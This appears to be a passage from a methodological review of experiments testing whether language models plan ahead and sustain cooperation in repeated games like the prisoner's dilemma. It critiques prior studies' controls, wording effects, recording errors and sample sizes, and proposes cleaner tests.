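| Cooperative path, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperative path, payoffs unknown | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |

Each percentage covers 220 rounds, so at 99.5% simulated planning missed the cooperative path in one round. The other four games gave similar results. With known payoffs, simulated planning followed the cooperative path in at least 99.5% of rounds in every game, while the other two methods scored 0%.

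The 100% scores in the top row are weak evidence of foresight, because a player scores 100% against its copy whether it always defects or always cooperates. Kang draws the same distinction and treats the cooperative path as the main test.

All three methods received the same rules, history, list of strategies and hint about the opponent, so the hint alone cannot explain why planning succeeded where the others failed. Kang concludes that reasoning agents can sustain cooperation without further training when they infer strategies and evaluate plans. But the methods also divided the work differently between the model and the surrounding program.

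| Task | Direct choice | Predict-then-act | Simulated planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the opponent | The model, if it does so at all | The model predicts one move | The model names a strategy |
| Comparing payoffs | The model, if it does so at all | The model, for the current round | The program, over later rounds |
| Choosing the move | The model | The model | The program |

Under simulated planning, Qwen supplied one strategy name per round, and the prompt already included the name to expect. The program chose the moves, and Qwen never had to compare a payoff now with payoffs later. If both players began by naming the cooperative strategy, the program cooperated, and the record then matched the hint. The result shows that Qwen could give a suitable name in that situation, but it is much better evidence that the simulation works than that Qwen plans ahead.

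The comparison also put Qwen at a disadvantage. For the baseline, Kang switched off Qwen's usual reasoning and asked for only an answer. In predict-then-act prompting, Kang's final query asked which option was best "in this round", which encourages the one-round calculation that leads to defection. Neither condition tested what Qwen would do if it could reason freely about the whole game.

Results from the Battle of the Sexes cast further doubt on Kang's explanation. Cooperating in that game requires no concern for the future, because matching the partner is the best reply in each round. A model that believed the hint should therefore have followed the specified path even if it looked only one round ahead, but predict-then-act prompting scored 0%. Something other than short-sightedness must have caused that failure, and it may have contributed to the failure in the prisoner's dilemma too.

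Measuring only the last few guaranteed rounds makes the cause of defection harder to find. Suppose two copies defect at the start and keep defecting. By round 190, each has overwhelming evidence that the hint was wrong, and defecting is the best reply to what it has seen. The opening moves would be more informative, because the hint was the model's only evidence at that point.

### Learning the payoffs

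The drop from 99.5% to 72.7% shows that planning becomes less reliable when the players don't know the payoffs. It is little evidence of how well Qwen learns the payoffs, because a formula estimated them.

For each of the four outcomes of a round, the program considered nine candidate payoffs, centred on the true one and spaced at half the standard deviation of the noise. That makes 6,561 possible payoff tables, including the correct one. After each reward, the program updated each table's probability, drew one table and simulated the plans with it, while the model still only named the opponent's strategy.

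Mutual cooperation also reveals only one of the four payoffs, R. The players learn nothing about T, the temptation to defect, until someone defects, so the program may draw a table in which defecting looks better than it is.

The two simpler methods may have given the model less information. Kang removed the payoffs from these methods' ordinary prompt templates, which list past moves but not rewards. A model that saw only the moves could not have learned the payoffs. Three fully cooperative runs out of 20 would produce the 15% for predict-then-act, so that result could reflect a few lucky starts.

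### Permanent punishment and the missing control

The cooperative strategy in Kang's prisoner's dilemma used temporary punishment instead of grim trigger. If one player defected, the other was supposed to defect for three rounds, and the first player was not supposed to retaliate. Both then went back to cooperating.

Kang's appendix nevertheless calculates the threshold of 0.4 using grim trigger, as a simpler substitute for the three-round rule. The three-round rule needs a slightly higher δ, about 0.418. At δ = 0.75, the punishment is easily severe enough to deter a first defection.

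It is less clear whether the offender would accept the punishment. If accepting means cooperating while the other player defects, the offender gets −5 in each of the three rounds. Defecting would earn 0 instead and would not prolong the punishment, so a self-interested offender would defect. Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this problem because the offender's obligation lasts until it cooperates.

According to the appendix, the code "now" uses the three-round rule, which suggests that an earlier version used permanent punishment. The results include no prisoner's dilemma games with permanent punishment, but another of the five games does use it. In that game, a helper supports a recipient who can work or shirk, and permanently withdraws support if the recipient ever shirks. Simulated planning followed the cooperative path in 99.5% of the scored rounds with known payoffs and 79.1% with unknown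 payoffs.

The score counts only rounds on the cooperative path, where there is nothing to punish, so it still does not test whether a model would carry out a permanent punishment. Kang describes the third experiment as also evaluating play off that path, but the reported scores do not measure it. To test this, an experimenter would have to insert a defection into the record and watch the model's next several moves.

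The experiment also used only one continuation probability, well above the threshold. Because the first 200 rounds were certain to be played, δ hardly mattered to most of the moves Kang scored. Against the three-round rule, a player who knew the game would end at round 200 should still cooperate through round 199. That player would score 91% over rounds 190 to 200, compared with 100% for one who correctly expected the game to continue.

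Planning scored above 91%, so the program must have cooperated in round 200 in at least 19 of the 20 runs. Cooperating was the right choice at δ = 0.75, but the program made that choice rather than the model.

Kang proposes a matched finite game as a control, but the results section gives no figures for it. The appendix suggests two rounds for the prisoner's dilemma, based on the expected length at the threshold of 0.4. The games had 200 guaranteed rounds and an average of three more, so a control with the same expected length would need 203.

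### Separating the model from the procedure

Kang's software can choose the opponent's strategy without a language model, using a formula that scores each candidate against the record. Running the same games in that mode would give a baseline for measuring what the model contributes. If cooperation stayed near 99.5%, Qwen's judgement would have added nothing measurable in this setting.

The opposite test removes the simulator and has the model plan. The experimenter states δ and the opponent's rule, leaves the model's reasoning on, and asks for the expected total from each plan before the model moves. The experimenter can then vary the wording of the question independently of δ. The table gives the correct answers against a known grim-trigger opponent, with the usual payoffs, when nobody has defected yet.

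| Question to the model | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Which move earns more in this round? | Defect | Defect |
| Which plan earns more over the rest of the game? | Defect | Cooperate |

An agreeable model would tend to cooperate in all four cases. A model that can plan but needs a reminder would answer all four correctly, but might defect at δ = 0.9 when prompted only for a move. Comparing its moves under that prompt with the two rows would show which question it was in effect answering.

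A correct answer is stronger evidence of a model's ability to plan when the prompt supplies less of the method. If the prompt gives the formula for the total payoffs from cooperating and from defecting, the model only has to fill in the numbers, so success is evidence of only a limited ability. When the model is asked only to maximise its total score over the whole game, it must work out for itself that later punishment matters.

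Kang told the models to expect the opponent to cooperate, which makes sense if the aim is to see whether they can follow a particular equilibrium. An experimenter could test whether the models use this hint in planning by telling half of them to expect constant defection. A model that plans from the hint should then defect at every δ, while one that merely tends to cooperate would not.

### Training for repeated play

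Kang presents planning during play as an alternative to training, arguing that different companies are unlikely to all train their agents in the same way. Other research focuses on the model itself. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) is about training for social interaction, and *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) is about strategies stored in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Coopshift* (2026) examines how post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, affects cooperation.

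Training can lead to the same error as predicting only one round ahead. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different moves, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the trainer rewards each move only with the points from its own round, the model learns to defect, even against grim trigger at δ = 0.9. If the reward also includes the points from all later rounds, the model learns to cooperate in the same game.

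Counting later points may not be enough to produce cooperation in self-play. When both copies usually defect, one that tries cooperating gets 0 points instead of 1, and its partner may not cooperate in return. Training can then settle on mutual defection even though both would earn more by cooperating.

A trained model that cooperates may not have learned to plan. If every training game had δ = 0.9, a fixed habit of cooperating until the opponent defects would earn as much as planning, so the test should use conditions absent from training, such as a δ below the grim-trigger threshold or a higher P.

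## Ruling out other explanations and faulty measurement

A model can make the same move a planner would make without considering later rounds, and a faulty program can record a move the model never made. To rule out a rival explanation, the experimenter needs a situation where that explanation and planning predict different moves.

### Recalled patterns

If a model plays well only because the prisoner's dilemma appeared in its training data, its play should change when the game no longer looks like the textbook version. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the payoffs, the names of the moves, or both. Their standard game lasted 16 rounds, with payoffs of T = 6, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1.

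The new names, Stag and Hare, come from the stag hunt, another famous game, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. The new payoffs were those of a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation earned 6 points and defecting against a cooperator earned 4, so cooperating was the best reply to a cooperator even in a single round.

Two of the published results tables appear to be swapped. The table for the name change shows copies of a model earning 96 points each by always cooperating, but 16 rounds at 4 points would give 64. The table for the combined change shows 64, where always cooperating would give 96. The paper's commentary follows the printed headings, so its claim that new names alone slow models' adaptation to scripted opponents seems to rest on results from the combined change.

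The table below matches each set of results to the payoffs that could have produced it. It gives a model's average total over five games against a copy of itself, using the study's simplest prompt.

| Model | Standard game | New names | New payoffs | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large | 61.4 | 52.6 | 66.2 | 96.0 |
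| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | 32.0 | 33.0 | 68.0 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 46.6 |
| *Both always cooperate* | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| *Both always defect* | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The models in the top row cooperated in every round of all four versions. Georgousis and colleagues take their 96 points as a sign that these models noticed the new incentives, but the models made the same moves as before and earned more for them. An unconditional cooperator would play the same way against copies of itself. These models did not cooperate unconditionally, because they defected in most rounds of the standard game against an opponent that always defected.

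Mistral Large cooperated more when the names and payoffs came from the same textbook game than when they came from different ones, which is the pattern recall would produce. This held in 16 of 18 comparisons across the study's three basic prompt styles.

Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before answering, did respond to the payoffs. It defected throughout the standard game and cooperated much more once the payoffs made cooperation the best reply to cooperation, although its five games varied widely. DeepSeek R1 mostly kept defecting. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium with the new payoffs, but cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the partner is more than one-third likely to cooperate. R1 therefore either put that likelihood at one-third or less, or was repeating a habit from the standard game.

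None of this tests foresight, because the new payoffs change the incentives within a single round. Raising P, as described earlier, avoids that problem. A model could still pass by putting the new numbers into a memorized grim-trigger formula, so a harder test uses a punishment that the formula doesn't cover.

Suppose the prompt states that the opponent will ignore a defection for one round and then defect forever. A defector gets 5 points twice before the punishment starts. With the usual payoffs and δ at 0.6, defecting is worth 5 + 3 + 0.9 = 8.9 points, compared with 7.5 for cooperating. The delay raises the δ threshold for cooperation from 0.5 to about 0.71, so a model that repeats the textbook answer will cooperate at 0.6 when it should defect.

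### Agreeableness

An agreeable model should respond more to kind wording than to δ. The prompt in *Nicer Than Humans* calls the moves Cooperate and Defect and tells the player to seek the most points "in the long run". A model given this prompt may cooperate because the names encourage kindness or because the instruction encourages patience.

Neutral labels don't solve the problem if the description of the moves is still loaded. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) called the moves Option A and Option B, but described Option A as giving 100 points to "your partner", who receives double. The payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0. GPT-4o chose Option A in 95 of 100 trials of this single decision, although it defected every time in Pal and colleagues' single-round game with lettered moves. Wording may not fully explain the difference, because Pal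 and colleagues ruled out further interaction, while Li and Shirado called it "uncertain".

A cleaner test pairs the model with a known grim-trigger opponent and uses two prompt wordings, each with δ set to 0 and to 0.9. One wording describes giving to a partner, and the other lists only letters and payoffs. Under both wordings, a model that plans should cooperate when δ is 0.9 and defect when it is 0. If a model cooperates 90% of the time at 0.9 and 70% of the time at 0, at most 20 percentage points of its cooperation can reflect concern for later rounds.

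Models differ in how much wording affects them, so an experimenter can't assume that a wording effect measured in one model applies to another. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same incentives as a story, as a formal mechanism and as a bare list of payoffs. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of the relevant rounds with the story and in about two-thirds with the other descriptions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 58% and 59% with all three. Only the story used the word "bluff", and the other versions displayed the permitted claims differently, so the cause of GPT-4o-mini's change is uncertain.

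*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found that repetition often lowered cooperation, but it compared one-shot choices with choices in the final round of the repeated game. Players who know a round is the last have no later payoffs to protect, and they may also be responding to earlier defections, so the first round would be a better comparison.

### Copying and habit

Copying and planning lead to the same move in most ordinary games, so the experimenter has to write histories in which they differ. A model might copy the opponent's last move, or it might repeat its own, which would keep any established pattern going.

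The table compares these habits with planning for prompts that state the opponent's rule and δ. In each pair of moves, the model's move comes first.

| Opponent and δ | Last round | Copy opponent | Repeat own move | Maximise this round | Always cooperate | Plan ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, 0.9, no defection yet | CC | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger, 0.25, no defection yet | CC | C | C | D | C | D |
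| Grim trigger, 0.75 | DC | C | D | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger, 0.75 | DD | D | D | D | C | D |
| Tit-for-tat, 0.75 | DD | D | D | D | C | C |

The last two rows are the most useful pair because they differ only in the stated rule, so a habit based only on past moves would produce the same answer in both.

A model that guessed at random would get all five answers right about once in 32 attempts, so the experimenter should repeat the test with new histories. Varying their length would also help, because the number of rounds shown can strongly affect a model's choices. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested histories of up to 80 rounds with explicit reasoning switched off. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma at every length. No sensible plan would explain Llama 4 Scout's results in another of the study's games, where it cooperated 0.7% of the time with two rounds of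 history, 99.3% with three and not at all with five.

### Whether more reasoning lowers cooperation

Li and Shirado took models that reason at length before answering and compared them with models from the same companies that do not. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in the single-decision prisoner's dilemma.

| Company | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
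|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking: 96 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all four pairs, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek V3 hardly ever cooperated, so R1's cooperation could not be much lower. The models within a pair may also differ in ways other than reasoning. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* warns that newer reasoning models differ from older ones in training data, size and safety tuning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the cleanest comparison because it is one model with thinking switched on or off, and its cooperation fell by only 4 points with thinking on.

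Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o played a one-shot game in which four players could each put 100 points into a common fund, which doubled the total and divided it equally. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it first wrote 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 57.7%. The instruction to reconsider may suggest that the first answer was wrong, but the effect of the added steps is too large to dismiss.

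A fall in single-round cooperation isn't evidence that a model reasons poorly about the future. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 100 points more than giving, whatever the partner does. A model that plans perfectly would defect if it expected no further interaction, but with the same payoffs it would cooperate against grim trigger if δ were above 0.5.

Li and Shirado's repeated version of the common-fund game comes closer to testing foresight. Groups of four models played ten rounds without knowing how long the game would last or, at first, that it would repeat. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups, whose players contributed about 20% of the time, averaged 740. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning can lock models into choices that are individually rational but harm the group.

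The o1 players lost money, but they may not have made a mistake. If everyone contributes, each player gets 200 points. A player who keeps the 100 points while the others contribute gets 250, and if nobody contributes, everyone gets 100. Permanent punishment therefore deters a defector only if δ is at least one-third (50/150) and the others would carry out the punishment. The prompts gave no value of δ, and contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every δ. The o1 players also contributed more often when they were grouped with GPT-4o, so they did not defect regardless of who was in their group.

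To distinguish better planning from greater selfishness, the experimenter should test the model with reasoning on and off, at both low and high δ, against an opponent known to play grim trigger. If reasoning improves planning, turning it on would lower cooperation at δ = 0.25 but raise it or leave it high at δ = 0.9. If reasoning makes the model more selfish without adding foresight, cooperation would fall at both values.

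### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasons can show a calculation or a misunderstanding that isn't visible in its moves. But they don't always show why it chose a move, because the model may write a justification for a choice it would have made anyway.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private notes that models wrote before acting in a collaboration task. The study accepts that some notes may rationalise a choice instead of determining it, but argues that patterns recurring across runs probably reflect something real about the decision. Recurrence is fairly weak support, because a model could produce the same rationalisation every time. The notes could also miss the cause of a failure. GPT-4.1-mini's notes contained little mention of withholding help, yet it performed poorly because it was bad at the task.

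Asking a model for its reasons can also change how it plays, as GPT-4o's fall from 96% to 33% shows. An experimenter who wants to know how a model plays by default should run some games without asking for reasons and compare the moves.

One better test checks whether errors in the reasoning carry over into the moves, as in the match where Gemini overestimated the expected length and then cooperated. Researchers can create such errors deliberately. They could copy a conversation in which the model has written that it expects nine more rounds, change "nine more rounds" to "one-third of a round", adjust the later arithmetic to match, and let the model choose its move. If it still cooperates with grim trigger, the written calculation probably isn't controlling the choice. If it switches to defection, the text can influence the move, although this does not prove that the original text did.

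This test requires reasoning that the experimenter can read and edit. If a model's reasoning is hidden, a short explanation written after the move is weaker evidence, because it can't have caused a choice the model has already made. A correct explanation does show that the model can do the calculation. If the model works out 30 points for cooperating and 14 for defecting but still defects, the problem lies in its goal or in how it acts on the answer.

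### Missing answers recorded as moves

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit of their own benchmark shows how easily a recording error can be mistaken for strategy. They ran 1,855 games between seven models, including 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and limited each response to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). Some reasoning models reached the limit before giving an answer, and in the prisoner's dilemma the program recorded an empty response as a defection without marking it as missing.

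Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's reasoning model, returned nothing in 78% of its turns (1,498 of 1,920). Its recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over the game, which the first release of the study described as strategically timed defection. That release also gave it a score of 1.10 on a statistical measure of rationality. The corrected analysis withdraws that score and gives the other six models scores of zero.

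Without the empty responses, cooperation across all the models barely declined.

| Rounds | Cooperation as first recorded | Cooperation among actual answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| 3–4 | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| 5–6 | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| 7–8 | 79.5% | 93.0% |
| 9–10 | 76.1% | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 76.0% | 89.5% |

The false decline in cooperation is especially misleading in a study of punishment. A model that cooperates in the early rounds and then runs out of tokens is recorded as defecting in every later round, which is the pattern grim trigger would produce after a defection. It could also be mistaken for backward induction as the end of the game approaches.

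Dropping the empty responses does not fully correct the data. Kimi K2's opponents were shown the false defections and may have retaliated, so some of their genuine answers are replies to moves that Kimi K2 never made. The answers that Kimi K2 did complete may also come from situations that were easier for it. For rounds 11 to 15, the program received 3,397 of 4,000 possible answers. Cooperation would have been 76% if every missing answer had been a defection, and about 91% if every one had been cooperation. Reporting that range is safer than choosing one treatment of the missing answers.

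The same fault can make a model that gives no usable answers appear to play perfectly. In the study's control auction, the program replaced unusable bids, including 89% of Kimi K2's, with half the bidder's private value, which is the equilibrium bid. Experimenters should therefore store every raw response, record failures as missing, and repeat the request or stop the game when a failure occurs. Georgousis and colleagues report a limit of 50 tokens, which leaves very little room for the step-by-step reasoning that some of their prompts request.

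### Endings and scores that mislead

Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their comparison with backward induction, which was flawed because the program had not run the game described in the first release. The manuscript described games of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, with a maximum that the players knew. In fact, every game lasted 15 rounds, and the players knew nothing about when it would end.

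Undisclosed round limits are a milder version of this fault. A 30-round limit, like the one in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, shortens the average game only from 10 rounds to 9.6 at δ = 0.9, but from 100 to 26 at δ = 0.99. A model that plays several games in one conversation might also notice that none goes past round 30. Researchers should publish the limit and the actual lengths of the games.

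A model can score well on some measures of insight without showing any. Georgousis and colleagues measure how soon a model understands its opponent by finding the first round after which it earns at least as much as the opponent in 90% of rounds. A player that always defects never earns less than its opponent in any round of the prisoner's dilemma, so by this measure it understands its opponent from round one. A better measure would be how many points the model loses compared with the best reply to its opponent.

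The names of scripted opponents can also be misleading. The "tit-for-tat" player in the same study chooses the best reply to the model's last move instead of copying it. In the prisoner's dilemma the best reply is always defection, so low cooperation with this player is sensible and is no evidence of how a model treats real tit-for-tat.

### How many games are enough

If a model's settings make its output almost deterministic, a hundred answers to the same prompt may contain little more information than one. Many of the averages in Georgousis and colleagues' tables have no variation across five games. This shows that the behavior is stable for that exact prompt, but not that it would stay the same if the wording changed slightly.

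Zheng and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 1.0 so that the models could show mixed strategies. A higher temperature makes repeated answers vary more, but a quirk in the prompt can still affect all of them. Testing new wordings, payoffs and histories provides more independent evidence than repeating the same prompt.

Rounds within a game are not independent either, since one early defection can determine everything that follows. If each game contributes m decisions and the correlation between decisions in the same game is r, then n decisions carry about as much information as

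n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For example, 20 games of ten rounds give 200 decisions. With a correlation of 0.8, they are worth only about 24 independent decisions.

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a fall in first-round cooperation from 80% to 60% when δ changes. Each game is independent and contributes one answer. The usual standards allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and require an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of games needed at each δ is about

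(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)².

The first bracket reflects the two standards, the second measures how much the answers vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. This gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 = 78.4, so the experimenter needs about 80 games at each δ, or 160 in total. With 20 games at each, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 29%. With five at each, a typical result would be about four cooperative openings against three, which is no evidence of a difference.

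If the 80 games at each δ use only a few wordings, the experimenter needs more games. With 20 games per wording and a correlation of 0.1 between games with the same wording, the required number rises by a factor of 2.9, to about 230. Using the same wordings at both values of δ reduces this problem, because a wording that makes the model more cooperative then raises cooperation equally at both.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a conservative formula to calculate that distinguishing a 57% win rate from an even contest would take 356 games per pair of models. They had between 10 and 18 games per pair, so they made no claims about individual pairs.

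If early events in a tournament or a connected group of games affect everything later, the whole run counts as one observation. Even three runs can be too few. *The Memory Curse* reports one average cooperation rate of 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 46.9 points across three runs. Two runs of nearly complete cooperation and one of nearly complete defection would produce those figures, and no run would then be close to the average. Researchers should show the individual runs as well as their mean.

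### From behavior to conclusions

The table assumes that the model's goal is to maximise its own points, that the experimenter has excluded missing answers, and that there are enough independent games to establish the pattern.

| Pattern | Conclusion it supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with an unknown partner at δ = 0.9 | The model is willing to cooperate | Planning, agreeableness, copying or recall |
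| Cooperates at every δ, including 0 | δ does not control its choice | It may be able to plan when asked |
| Defects at every δ against an unknown partner | None about foresight | It may plan well but expect defection |
| Defects at δ = 0.9 against a known grim-trigger opponent | It failed to choose the best reply | It may have misread the rules or looked only at the current round |
| Cooperates until a known last round, then defects | It distinguishes the last round from earlier ones | It may have memorised a rule about endings |
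| Never forgives an opponent that goes on cooperating regardless | Its moves fit grim trigger in that game | Exploitation, or win-stay, lose-shift |
| Changes with the labels but not with δ | Wording affects its choice | It may still plan under other wordings |
| Cooperates at 0.9 and defects at 0.25 against known grim trigger, under several wordings | It responds correctly to the chance of later rounds | It may be applying a recalled threshold |
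| Also adjusts correctly when only P changes or the punishment starts late | It takes the later payoffs into account | It may not do so in longer or less explicit games |
| After mutual defection, returns to cooperation with known tit-for-tat but not with known grim trigger, at δ = 0.75 | It uses the opponent's rule to choose its move | It may have memorised advice about each named strategy, unless the prompt leaves out the names |
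| Writes the correct totals but makes the wrong move | It can do the calculation | It may have another goal, or the written reasoning may not control its move |
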